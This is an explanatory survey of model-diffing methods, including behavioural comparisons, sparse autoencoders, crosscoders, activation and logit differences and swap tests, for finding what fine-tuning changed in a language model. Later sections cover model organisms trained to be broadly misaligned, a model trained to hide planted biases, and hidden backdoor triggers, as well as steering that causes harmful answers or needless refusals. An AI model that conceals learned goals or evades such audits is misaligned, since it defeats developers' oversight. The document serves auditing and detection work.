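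Some traits were much easier to find than others. A wish to influence the world showed up in 88% of clusters, but opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up in only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to play that role. Yet prompts about LGBTQ rights were among the best at exposing other traits, revealing 87% of them. For example, a model with a Hindu persona responded to a statement about same-sex attraction by discussing the Vedas. A prompt can therefore be useful even if nobody expects the model to change on the prompt's subject.

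Side effects of fine-tuning are harder to find than the effects of an instruction to play a character, because the instruction affects almost every answer while a side effect may appear in only a few.

### Three real modifications

Pope and colleagues then studied three modified models, using three sets of prompts. In Persona, the model says whether it would make statements that express a trait or opinion. In BOLD, it completes Wikipedia sentences from their openings, and in TruthfulQA, it answers questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of confirmed descriptions over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets.

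| Modification | Persona (135 clusters) | BOLD (50 clusters) | TruthfulQA (15 clusters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Ten factual edits | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

In this case of distillation, which means training one model on another's output, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. As expected, it analysed prompts step by step and strayed off topic less. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest that it inherited these attitudes from DeepSeek's training on human feedback. Without a matched control, however, nobody can tell whether the reasoning mattered or whether training on any well-behaved answers would have had the same effect.

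The unlearning experiment used a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The pipeline found no change in the model's responses to the Persona statements. On BOLD, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles. None of the confirmed descriptions of these changes mentioned Harry Potter. The damage was mild (the highest AUC was 0.644), but a developer who tested only the Persona statements would have missed it.

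Pope and colleagues take the zero in the table as a sign that the pipeline doesn't produce false differences. The zero is some evidence of that, but a null test would be more direct. The zero also doesn't show that the two models were equivalent on those prompts.

### Why did the edited model talk about Albania?

The most surprising result came from the smallest intervention, in which Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in a Llama 3 model using ROME, a method that rewrites a fact directly in the weights. For example, the edits were meant to make the model say that the theatre director Abel Seyler died in Tirana, Albania, that Mohammad Naseem died in Tajikistan, and that the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, entered service in 1980. The edits worked by the usual measure, raising accuracy on the new facts from 36% to 98%.

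But the edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the USSR in answers on other subjects. When it completed sentences about entertainers, it often turned them into exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. The description of this habit had an AUC of 0.88 in its own cluster and 0.56 elsewhere, so the habit was local to that cluster. Related political digressions, however, appeared with all three sets of prompts. The model also tended to turn ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, and it seemed more likely to justify deception or harm.

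A standard yes-or-no test detected almost none of this. The test compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next token for each of the 135 traits in Persona. The average change was about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the test measures only that token, it can't detect when two models agree with a statement equally often but write entirely different explanations.

Pope and colleagues suggest that the Tirana edit may have caused the Albanian digressions, and that the question format of the editing data may explain the questionnaires. Repeating the edits without Tirana would be a simple way to test the first hypothesis.

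The evidence for the change in ethics is weaker than for the digressions. According to one confirmed description, the edited model treats a sandbox, a restricted environment for testing AI, as a form of imprisonment, but the description's AUC was only 0.58. Results for such subtle changes also depend on which model does the blind testing. One testing model confirmed an average of 29 descriptions of the edited model across the three sets of prompts, while two others confirmed 14 and 17. For reasoning distillation, where the change was large, the counts were closer, at 53, 53 and 45.

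Even a confirmed description may be partly wrong, because it usually combines several claims and one accurate claim may be enough to tell the models apart. A developer can test each claim separately on new answers.

### Language models or sparse autoencoders?

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between models by applying both to the same set of answers. The prompts were 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

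In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group in one hypothesis, such as "the adapted model gives shorter answers". The software discards any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of features. Only a few of its many features are active at a time, and each tends to match a recognisable concept. Kempf and colleagues adapted the method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The activations come from a separate "reader" model that processes the answers, so the method needs no access to the internals of the two models being compared. The features whose frequency differs most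 between the two models' answers become hypotheses about what changed. Jiang and colleagues used about 65,000 features and found that asking a language model for the differences cost two to eight times as much.

Kempf and colleagues also gave the reader the user's prompt. The meaning of an answer such as "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the user asked about helping a friend or hurting one.

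#### How often, and how reliably?

A judge model then checked each hypothesis h on 500 new prompts. For prompt i, let Jᵢ be 1 if the behaviour is present and stronger in the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it is stronger in the other model, and 0 if the hypothesis doesn't apply or the judge can't separate the answers. Then

frequency(h) = (number of prompts with Jᵢ ≠ 0) / n

accuracy(h) = (number of prompts with Jᵢ = 1) / (number of prompts with Jᵢ ≠ 0)

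where n is the number of prompts. Frequency measures how often the hypothesis applies, and accuracy measures how often it names the right model when it does.

One of the test models was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. The judge found a difference in harmful advice on 17 of the 500 prompts, and the fine-tuned model was worse on all 17. The other 483 prompts don't count towards accuracy. Many everyday requests give a model little occasion to offer dangerous advice, so the low frequency doesn't mean that the behaviour is rare when people ask for advice.

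Seventeen cases are also too few to show that the hypothesis is always right. If its true accuracy were 84%, it would still get 17 out of 17 about one time in 20.

It is better to keep frequency and accuracy separate and have a person judge how serious each behaviour is. The two could be combined into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which is the share of prompts where the hypothesis was right minus the share where it was wrong. The harmful-advice hypothesis would then score 0.034, while the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers, with an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, would score 0.73. A developer who read only the top of a list sorted by this score would learn about answer length and might never reach the dangerous advice.

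#### An undocumented change in Gemini

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview, without knowing what had changed. Both methods detected a change in the use of tables. The language-model method described tables as a way to present organised information, while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. A direct count confirmed that tables had become more common, rising from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. Typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1% of answers.

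The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall. The language-model method was better at describing broad behaviour, while the autoencoder method was better at picking out particular symbols and wording. Only the language-model method detected that the risky-finance model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. A developer who can run only one method would probably find the language model's hypotheses easier to act on, and can check many of them with a simple count, as with the tables.

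### BehaviorBox and the prediction of existing text

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, instead of comparing the models' free-form answers. Both models process the same documents, and the software records the probability that each model assigns to every word.

Tjuatja and Neubig used about 80 million words from websites, books, research papers, code and encyclopedias. They represented each word by 768 numbers that capture its meaning in context, plus the two probabilities. They scaled up the probabilities so that the other 768 numbers didn't outweigh them, then trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists of 770 numbers. Each resulting feature picks out words that occur in similar contexts and show a similar gap between the two models' probabilities.

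Next, the researchers kept only the groups where the two models' probabilities for the words typically differed by more than 0.1, or where one model's probability was typically more than about 2.7 times the other's. A language model labelled these groups, and the researchers corrected or removed bad labels.

One comparison was between a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and its chat version. The chat version had clearly worse average perplexity (13.9 against 9.9, where lower is better), but that average hid where each model did better. The chat version was better in 17 of the 26 groups that BehaviorBox found, including conversational phrases and several features of narrative style. The original was better at details such as source attributions and archival formatting.

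A model that predicts a word better than another model doesn't always write it more often. Tjuatja and Neubig checked this for eight words and symbols in text freely generated by two 13-billion-parameter models. The frequencies of six differed significantly in the expected direction, but only three (tabs, commas and "https") would remain significant after the Holm correction for eight comparisons. BehaviorBox is therefore a good source of hypotheses about an adapted model, but a developer still has to test them on the model's answers. It also requires the models' word probabilities, which a company that rents a model through an online service may not be able to obtain.

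### Rare behaviours and hidden assumptions

Pope and colleagues' pipeline is poorly suited to rare behaviours. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share r of the adapted model's answers and never in the original's, and that the testing model always recognises it but otherwise can't tell the two apart. Then

AUC = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.5 = 0.5 + r/2

A behaviour that appears in 3.4% of answers gives an AUC of only 0.517. With 400 judgements, the strict threshold requires an AUC of 0.60, which the behaviour would reach only if it appeared in about 20% of the answers in a cluster. The pipeline may not propose the behaviour at all, because a sample of 20 answers would contain no example of it half the time.

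Kempf and colleagues' accuracy measure works better for rare behaviours because it ignores prompts where the behaviour is absent. If the models were equally likely to give the worse advice, the fine-tuned one would give it in all 17 cases by chance only about once in 131,000 tries. Narrower clusters also help, because a behaviour that is rare across all prompts may be common among prompts about investments.

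Much rarer failures can be missed even in thousands of answers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a coding error that typically appears in none of 2,000 answers, either before or after fine-tuning. With no errors in 2,000 answers, the true rate could still be up to about 0.15%, and it took a few hundred thousand answers to show that fine-tuning had made the error rarer. The paper's method estimates such rates from token probabilities with far fewer answers, but it works only after someone has specified the failure.

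Tests can also miss a change because their prompts never bring it out. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of their methods detected this assumption, but both detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

The researchers then investigated why. The model did assume the user was female when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, so the fine-tuning had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption. Even when the researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts, the model assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of the answers, about the same rate as the original model. They also found no significant difference on a further 513 promising prompts selected from almost 20,000.

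The judge was unreliable on this question too. It labelled the advice to dress modestly, "especially for women", as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral in another. Better prompts and a clearer rule for the judge might have exposed the change. If not, a developer would have to look beyond the answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) builds on the observation that changes may show in a model's token probabilities even on unrelated text. This approach is part of the study of model internals.

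### Choosing prompts for a new domain

Since the prompts determine what a comparison can find, a developer should use several sets and report each one separately. A company that has fine-tuned a model to advise tenants might choose these:

| Set of prompts | Example | Possible discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected use | "My landlord wants to keep my deposit. What can I do?" | Missing warnings or overconfident advice |
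| Neighbouring subjects | "Can my employer change my hours?" | Housing law applied where it doesn't belong |
| General use | "Plan a birthday dinner for six." | Legal language or very short answers |
| Opinions and values | "Is it ever right to break a promise?" | Changes in attitude or persona |
| Format of the training data | A recipe request laid out like a case file | Behaviour that depends on the layout |

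Real requests, with personal details removed, are the best source for the first set. Public collections such as WildChat can supply the general set, but they may include almost nothing on housing. The opinion prompts are included because Pope and colleagues found that contentious statements could expose unrelated traits.

A developer can also use the training data to come up with further prompts. Ye and colleagues found that a frontier language model predicted side effects correctly 86% of the time, compared with 63% for human researchers on the same datasets. A developer can show such a model a sample of the training data, ask what else the training might change, and write prompts to check each prediction. Answers to this open question will probably be less reliable than the 86% figure suggests, because guessing would have been right half the time in the study.

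Searching the training data for odd combinations can also help. Jiang and colleagues found that Tulu 3's training data linked mathematics prompts in a special format to the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model trained on that data had learned to add the phrase when a prompt used that format. A legal dataset might similarly link a type of client to a standard disclaimer.

The comparison should also resemble actual use. Pope and colleagues cut answers off at 112 tokens to save money, so they would not notice if the model stopped including a warning at the end of a long reply. Their method also covers only one exchange at a time, so it can't detect a habit that develops over a conversation. A developer should allow full-length answers, use the sampling settings planned for deployment and include some longer conversations.

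Neither Pope and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues compared their modified models with a matched control. A developer who has such a control should run the search twice, first comparing the adapted model with the original and then comparing it with the control. Testing 200 descriptions in each comparison would cost about $36 in total at Pope and colleagues' prices, excluding the cost of generating the answers.

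Researchers then need to confirm any important discovery on new prompts written for that behaviour. If the behaviour appears again, they can add these prompts to the fixed test suite for later versions of the model.

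## What do a model's internals reveal about the change?

A model's written answers don't reveal every change, as with the Gemma model that assumed its users were women. A developer who has the weights of both the original and fine-tuned models can also run them on the same text and use software to compare their activations or the probabilities they give to each possible next token.

Fine-tuning slightly changes nearly everything inside a model. Thousands of numbers shift at every layer, and a list of those shifts would be useless to a developer. The methods below summarise the differences in a form a person can read, such as a set of concepts or a list of words.

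### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* extends the sparse autoencoder, described in the previous section, to two models at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. Both models read the same text. For each token, software records the activations at one layer of the original model (h₀) and of the adapted model (h₁).
2. An encoder reads both lists and gives each of many thousands of features a strength, fⱼ. For any one token, most strengths are zero.
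3. Each feature has two directions, uⱼ for the original model and vⱼ for the adapted one. The crosscoder combines them with the strengths to rebuild each model's activations.

ĥ₀ = Σ fⱼuⱼ + b₀

ĥ₁ = Σ fⱼvⱼ + b₁

Here b₀ and b₁ are constant offsets. Both models share the same strengths, so a feature is active on the same tokens in both, and only its directions can differ. Training looks for the encoder, directions and offsets that minimise

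loss = ‖h₀ − ĥ₀‖² + ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is a list of numbers. The first two terms grow when the rebuilt activations are inaccurate. The last term, called an L1 penalty, adds an amount for each active feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its directions, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the crosscoder could combine all its features on every token, and few of them would match a recognisable concept.

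If only the adapted model uses a concept, its feature needs a long vⱼ, while uⱼ can shrink to nothing. The relative size of the two directions is

R = ½ × [1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖vⱼ‖, ‖uⱼ‖)]

where max picks the longer of the two. R runs from 0 to 1, as these invented examples show:

| Length in original | Length in adapted | R | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Only in the original (0 to 0.1) |
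| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | Only in the adapted model (0.9 to 1) |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | None |

The concept in the last row became twice as strong. It falls between the categories, although a change of that size could easily matter to a user. R also depends only on lengths, so it doesn't detect when a direction has turned but kept the same length.

### How a shared feature can look new

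*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that many seemingly new features already exist in the base model. The paper's crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as present only in the chat version, but most of those labels were wrong. The crosscoder's L1 penalty can cause two kinds of error.

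In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty reduces a direction's length to zero when its true length is small but not zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and its true length in one model's activations is c. If the crosscoder gives it length d, that model's share of the loss is (c − d)² + λd, which is lowest at d = c − λ/2, or at d = 0 if c − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 1, a concept with length 1.0 in the adapted model shrinks to 0.5, and the same concept with length 0.4 in the original model shrinks to 0. R is then 1 instead of 0.8.

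In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder stores one shared concept as separate features for the two models. The penalty doesn't discourage this. If both directions have length 2 and the strength is 1, a shared feature adds 1 × (2 + 2) = 4 to the penalty, and two separate features add 2 each, for the same total. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one labelled original-only and the other chat-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction. The concept can also have a single feature in one model and be represented by a combination of several features in the other.

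To detect both errors, they measured how much each chat-only feature could help to rebuild the original model's activations. This method, called Latent Scaling, finds the multiplier β₀ that minimises

Σ ‖β₀fⱼvⱼ − h₀‖²

over a large body of text, and then finds β₁ in the same way with h₁ in place of h₀. If β₀/β₁ is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat version. If it is near 1, the feature is equally present in both models. Applying the calculation only to the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild exposes complete shrinkage. Applying it to the part that the crosscoder did rebuild exposes latent decoupling, because other features have taken over the work.

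The remedy was a method called BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the features with the largest values of fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖) across a batch of text, here about 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. This no longer penalises short directions, and it discourages decoupling because splitting a concept in two uses up an extra feature within the limit. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed both tests, and Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and for medical knowledge.

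Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and even a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, therefore advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

### Do the chat features matter?

Minder and colleagues tested whether their chat-only features influence what the model writes. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added a chosen set of chat features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used the KL divergence described earlier to measure how far the resulting token probabilities were from the chat model's own.

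Among the 3,176 BatchTopK crosscoder features with the highest R, the top-ranked half closed 50% of the gap between the two models near the start of the answer, while the bottom half closed only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so R did not show which features were important. Ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling did identify the influential ones.

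The features still cover only part of what changed. Using all of them closed 78% of the gap near the start of the answer but 59% over full answers, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A developer who reads every chat-only feature therefore gets a good account of how answers begin but a much poorer one of how they continue.

Some features were surprisingly specific. One had a strength of 57 on the question "When were you scared?" and only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model's own experience. Another responded to false statements by the user. Several concerned refusal, each with its own trigger. One activated strongly on a remark about disliking French people and not at all on a question about building a bomb. If fine-tuning weakened only one of these refusal features, the average refusal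 rate might barely change.

About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Plain web text lacks these markers, so a developer comparing chat models should include conversations in the text given to both models.

### Finding smaller changes

Narrow fine-tuning changes a model much less than turning a base model into a chat model does, and ordinary crosscoders often miss the change. Suppose a model's activations have a length of 100 and fine-tuning adds a change of length 2. Leaving out the change adds only 4 to the squared-error loss, compared with a total squared length of 10,000. A crosscoder that can use only a few features per token therefore barely reduces its loss by using one of them to represent the change.

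Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss that concerns only the difference between the models:

delta loss = ‖(h₁ − h₀) − Σ fⱼ(vⱼ − uⱼ)‖²

In the example, leaving out the change would now incur the full penalty from this term. The sum covers only a reserved group of features, 80% of the dictionary, so features shared by both models can't account for the difference. The training text also includes ordinary prompts followed by answers from either the original or the adapted model, and both models process both kinds of answer. These answers bring out differences that web text might not.

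The method was tested on ten *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. One had learned a guessing game in which it hid the word "gold", and one had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers. The other six were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and had become misaligned beyond those topics.

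For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three reserved features with the most one-sided directions and used them for *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but it agreed when they added the cake feature. In the misaligned models, adding one feature increased harmful answers and subtracting it reduced them. Adding that feature to the original model also caused misaligned answers, which suggests that fine-tuning had activated something already present. Adding a separate feature that controlled refusal made the models refuse harmless questions.

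By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten organisms. An earlier variant that sets aside shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four (or five, according to one passage of the paper). The cat model was the least convincing success, because steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts and, in the original model, encouraged talk of animals in general.

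The researchers knew what each organism had learned when they judged whether a feature matched it, which made it easier to declare a match. In most organisms only the top candidate had any effect, so a developer with three candidates can expect some to have no effect. Kassem and colleagues also ran a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative sizes all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, and no feature passed the steering test. This result is reassuring, but the null test is easy to pass because identical models compute identical activations from the same text. A matched control would be a harder test because it does differ from the original.

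#### Models with different designs

A developer may also want to compare unrelated models, for instance before replacing one company's model with another's. A crosscoder can handle activation lists of different lengths because each model can have its own encoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some features for each model by fixing the other model's direction for those features at zero. On artificial data with known answers, this design recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually also produced more false positives.

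Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B found a Qwen feature linked to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature linked to American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature shifted that model's answers in the expected direction. An ordinary crosscoder found only a broad version of the Qwen feature that was less exclusive to Qwen.

### The Activation Difference Lens

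Training a crosscoder takes a great deal of text (about 200 million tokens for Delta-Crosscoder). Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that a simple average can reveal a surprising amount. Their Activation Difference Lens starts with 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Both models read the first five tokens of each passage, and for each position j the software computes

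δⱼ = average of (h₁ − h₀) over all passages

at the model's middle layer. Differences that depend on the passage tend to cancel in the average. What remains is a shift that the fine-tuned model carries with it whatever it reads.

The next step is to translate δ into words. The logit lens does this by treating δ as if it came from the last layer and applying the model's final calculation, which turns activations into a score for each token. Patchscope instead inserts δ into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, then records which word the model produces. Patchscope worked better. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the organisms, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data.

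The researchers also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the finance model pitched high-growth stocks, and a model trained on false baking facts began writing something like a baking manual. The steered text resembled the fine-tuning data in content and often in format, although the software had been given none of that data.

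#### How well did an agent identify the training?

To test how useful these readings are, the researchers gave them to investigating agents based on GPT-5. Each agent had to describe what an unknown fine-tune had taught the model, and a second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some agents could also question the original and fine-tuned models.

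| What the agent had | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Lens readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no lens readings | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped more than asking a larger number of questions. But an agent could score 2 by identifying only the general area of the training, such as medicine, which a developer who carried out the fine-tuning already knows. The specific details required for a score of 4 are closer to what the developer doesn't know, and even the best agent reached that score for fewer than a third of the organisms.

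Kassem and colleagues compared the lens with Delta-Crosscoder using the same grading scale. The two did about equally well on false facts and misalignment, both scored perfectly on the word game, and the lens did better on the cat model. The comparison was only approximate. They took the lens's best published scores and gave their own grader a fixed set of steered answers and example texts, with no chance to ask questions. Their crosscoder had also trained on some of the fine-tuning data by default, so those example texts may have given the grader extra help. (They report that leaving this data out made no qualitative difference to the features.)

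### Are model organisms too easy to read?

These results come from models trained on a single subject. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by treating all text as if it were about baking. That would produce a constant shift, which is what the average measures.

The lens's developers tested this explanation by taking models trained on false facts and replacing their activations along δ with those of the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. In two of them, it also improved predictions of unrelated text, so the constant shift had been harming those predictions. The result for the third, a small Gemma model, was unclear because replacing activations in almost any direction disrupted it. Overall, the shift looks like a form of overfitting.

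If that is right, varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into a set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one web passage for every ten documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average score rose above 2. The mixture sometimes also weakened the false beliefs, especially in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so the trace may have faded partly because the model had learned less.

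Broader fine-tunes behave more like the mixtures. General chat training left little or no readable trace, and domain adaptation for work with images and text left a weaker, only partly readable one. *CapTrack*'s legal and medical mixtures were about half general data, so they are closer to these cases than to the cake model. Finding nothing with the lens in such a model is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

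The same doubt applies to Delta-Crosscoder, which was tested on the same kinds of model organisms. Its ten-out-of-ten result may not carry over to a company's legal assistant. A more realistic test would be to plant a small unwanted behaviour in a large and varied domain dataset, then check whether the method finds it among the intended changes.

### Differences in token probabilities

*Diff Mining* copes better with mixed data. It looks at the scores, called logits, that a model computes for every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a token v that might follow a text x, the change is

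Δ(v, x) = score of v in the adapted model − score of v in the original

Both models process the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 ordinary passages. At each position, the software lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

Comparing the two models' logits can reveal changes far too small to affect their answers. Suppose the probability of "cake" after some unrelated sentence rises from 0.001% to 0.03%. Both models would almost never write the word there. But if the other logits stay about the same, the logit for "cake" has risen by about 3.4, the natural logarithm of 30. A similar rise at thousands of positions would put "cake" near the top of a list of tokens ranked by how much their logits rose.

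*Diff Mining* compared its method with the Activation Difference Lens on models whose training data ranged from fine-tuning text alone to a mixture with twice as much web text as fine-tuning text. At every ratio, the new method found more relevant words, and an agent given those words scored higher. This is probably because the lens needs a strong constant shift, while the new method's ranking can combine many faint ones. Two of the lens's developers, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, also worked on *Diff Mining*, so the comparison probably used the lens as intended.

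A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted biases. Other researchers had taught the model false beliefs about what earns a high score during training, such as that recipes should contain chocolate even when it is completely inappropriate. They had then trained it to hide these beliefs. The leading words related to at least a third of the biases and included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language involved in one bias) and the names of several chemical elements.

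The biases that the comparison revealed depended on the text the models were given. A bias about naming colours in Spanish answers appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, and another, about writing probabilities as odds, appeared with school arithmetic problems. A developer should therefore run the comparison on several kinds of text, including some from the target domain.

The method can also group words that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one group consisted of baking words and another mostly of programming terms. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. A developer might never have thought to test for this kind of stylistic side effect.

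A word that has become more likely doesn't by itself show which behaviour changed. The researchers could connect "chocolate" to a bias because they had the list of 52 biases. Someone without the list would know only that the word had become more likely, and would need to ask the model for recipes to find out what that means. Changes that aren't tied to particular words, such as a tendency to agree with the user, are probably harder to spot.

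*Diff Mining* doesn't need activations, but it needs both models' scores for all tokens, so it has the same drawback as BehaviorBox for rented models. The two models must also split text into tokens in the same way, as a model and its fine-tuned version normally do.

### False leads from the training prompts

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model from someone else may worry about a planted trigger, a word or topic in the prompt that switches on a hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained small models with such triggers and compared methods based on weights, activations and token probabilities. Each method failed on some version of the models, so finding nothing with one method doesn't show that a model has no trigger. The scores measured how highly each method ranked a word the researchers had chosen in advance,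 but a real investigator wouldn't know which word to look for.

Each model also had a matched control, trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers throughout. Some apparent discoveries also appeared in the controls. In one case, words about refusal ranked as high for a control as for the model with the hidden behaviour. The words showed that training had involved refusals, but they were not evidence of a trigger. Most earlier work on these methods compared a fine-tuned model only with its original, so similar false leads may have gone unnoticed.

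Developers of domain models face the same problem in a milder form. Any legal fine-tune will probably raise the scores of legal words. Developers can compare the adapted model with the control and set aside whatever the two share, which leaves a shorter list to investigate.

### From a reading to a claim about behaviour

Suppose a reading of a legal model's internals shows that the words most specific to it are "sue", "liability" and "damages". This would fit a model that has begun to treat ordinary quarrels as legal disputes, but it would also fit one that has merely learned the vocabulary of its field and uses it only where it belongs.

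The developer can do the first check without access to the internals, by writing new prompts about everyday disagreements, such as a neighbour's loud music or a friend who hasn't returned a book, and counting how often the adapted model and the control suggest legal action. If the rates are the same, the reading has revealed a change in vocabulary but no difference in behaviour that a user would notice on these prompts.

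If the adapted model makes legal suggestions more often, steering can test whether the direction contributes to the behaviour. Adding the direction to the original model shows what it can cause. Subtracting it from the adapted model is more informative, because a fall in legal suggestions is evidence that the model relies on the direction when it answers normally. The developer should also subtract an unrelated direction of the same length, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. If legal suggestions fall then too, the first result is only weak evidence that the model relies on the direction being tested.

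Barez and colleagues caution that even successful steering shows only that a direction influences behaviour. Steering may alter several features at once, or produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another. Subtracting the direction might suppress useful legal advice along with the unwanted kind. The steered model therefore needs the same ability and safety tests as any other modified model before anyone relies on the direction to repair the change.

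## Which parts of the model cause the changed behaviour?

Steering shows whether a direction can influence behaviour, but not which layers, or smaller components inside them, produced the change. Knowing this could help a developer undo an unwanted change.

Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning can't show which parts of the model cause a changed behaviour, because a layer's weights may change a great deal without affecting that behaviour. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that fine-tuning runs that moved the weights by similar distances could have very different effects on general abilities. A layer whose weights barely changed may also contribute to the changed behaviour by passing on the output of layers that did change.

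### The swap test

Researchers test whether a part of the model causes a change in behaviour by copying that part from the original model into the fine-tuned one, or the reverse, and repeating the behavioural test. This is possible because fine-tuning normally doesn't change the model's architecture, so every layer of the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original.

The copied part can be a set of weights or a set of activations. To swap weights, the developer puts one layer's adapted weights into the original model and leaves the rest unchanged. With LoRA, this means adding the trained matrices for that layer only. To swap activations, the developer runs both models on the same text and overwrites one layer's activations in the original model with those from the adapted model. The original model's later layers then use the copied activations as input.

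Researchers often use the second method, activation patching, on a single model with two prompts. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model processes "The Colosseum is in" while the software inserts an activation recorded from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the city.

The result of a swap is easiest to read as a share of the whole shift:

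share reproduced = (S₀ − S_swap) / (S₀ − S₁)

The fraction of the shift that a swap reproduces is (S₀ − S_swap)/(S₀ − S₁), where S₀ is the original model's score, S₁ is the adapted model's, and S_swap is the original model's score after the swap. Suppose the original refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests and the adapted model refuses 60%. Copying just one block of layers from the adapted model into the original lowers its refusal rate to 72%. The block reproduces (90 − 72)/(90 − 60) = 18/30, or 60% of the shift.

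The developer then puts the original block into the adapted model. If refusals rise only from 60% to 66%, restoring the block has removed 6 of the 30 percentage points, or 20% of the shift. The two results are compatible because the block can cause most of the shift by itself, and so can the other changed parts without it.

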